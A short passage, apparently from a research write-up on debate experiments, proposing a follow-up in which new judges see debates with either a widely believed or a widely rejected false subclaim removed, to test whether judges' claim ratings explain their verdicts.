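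A fifth group of new judges could test whether the ratings help explain verdicts. For some of them, the experimenter would remove the false subclaim that the claims-first judges most often accepted in each debate. For the others, the experimenter would remove a false subclaim that most judges had rejected, made by the same debater. All the new judges would give only a verdict. If the ratings identify the errors that affect verdicts, removing the widely believed subclaim should move more judges away from that debater. If both removals have the same effect, the ratings do little to explain how judges decided, though they still show which false subclaims judges believed.
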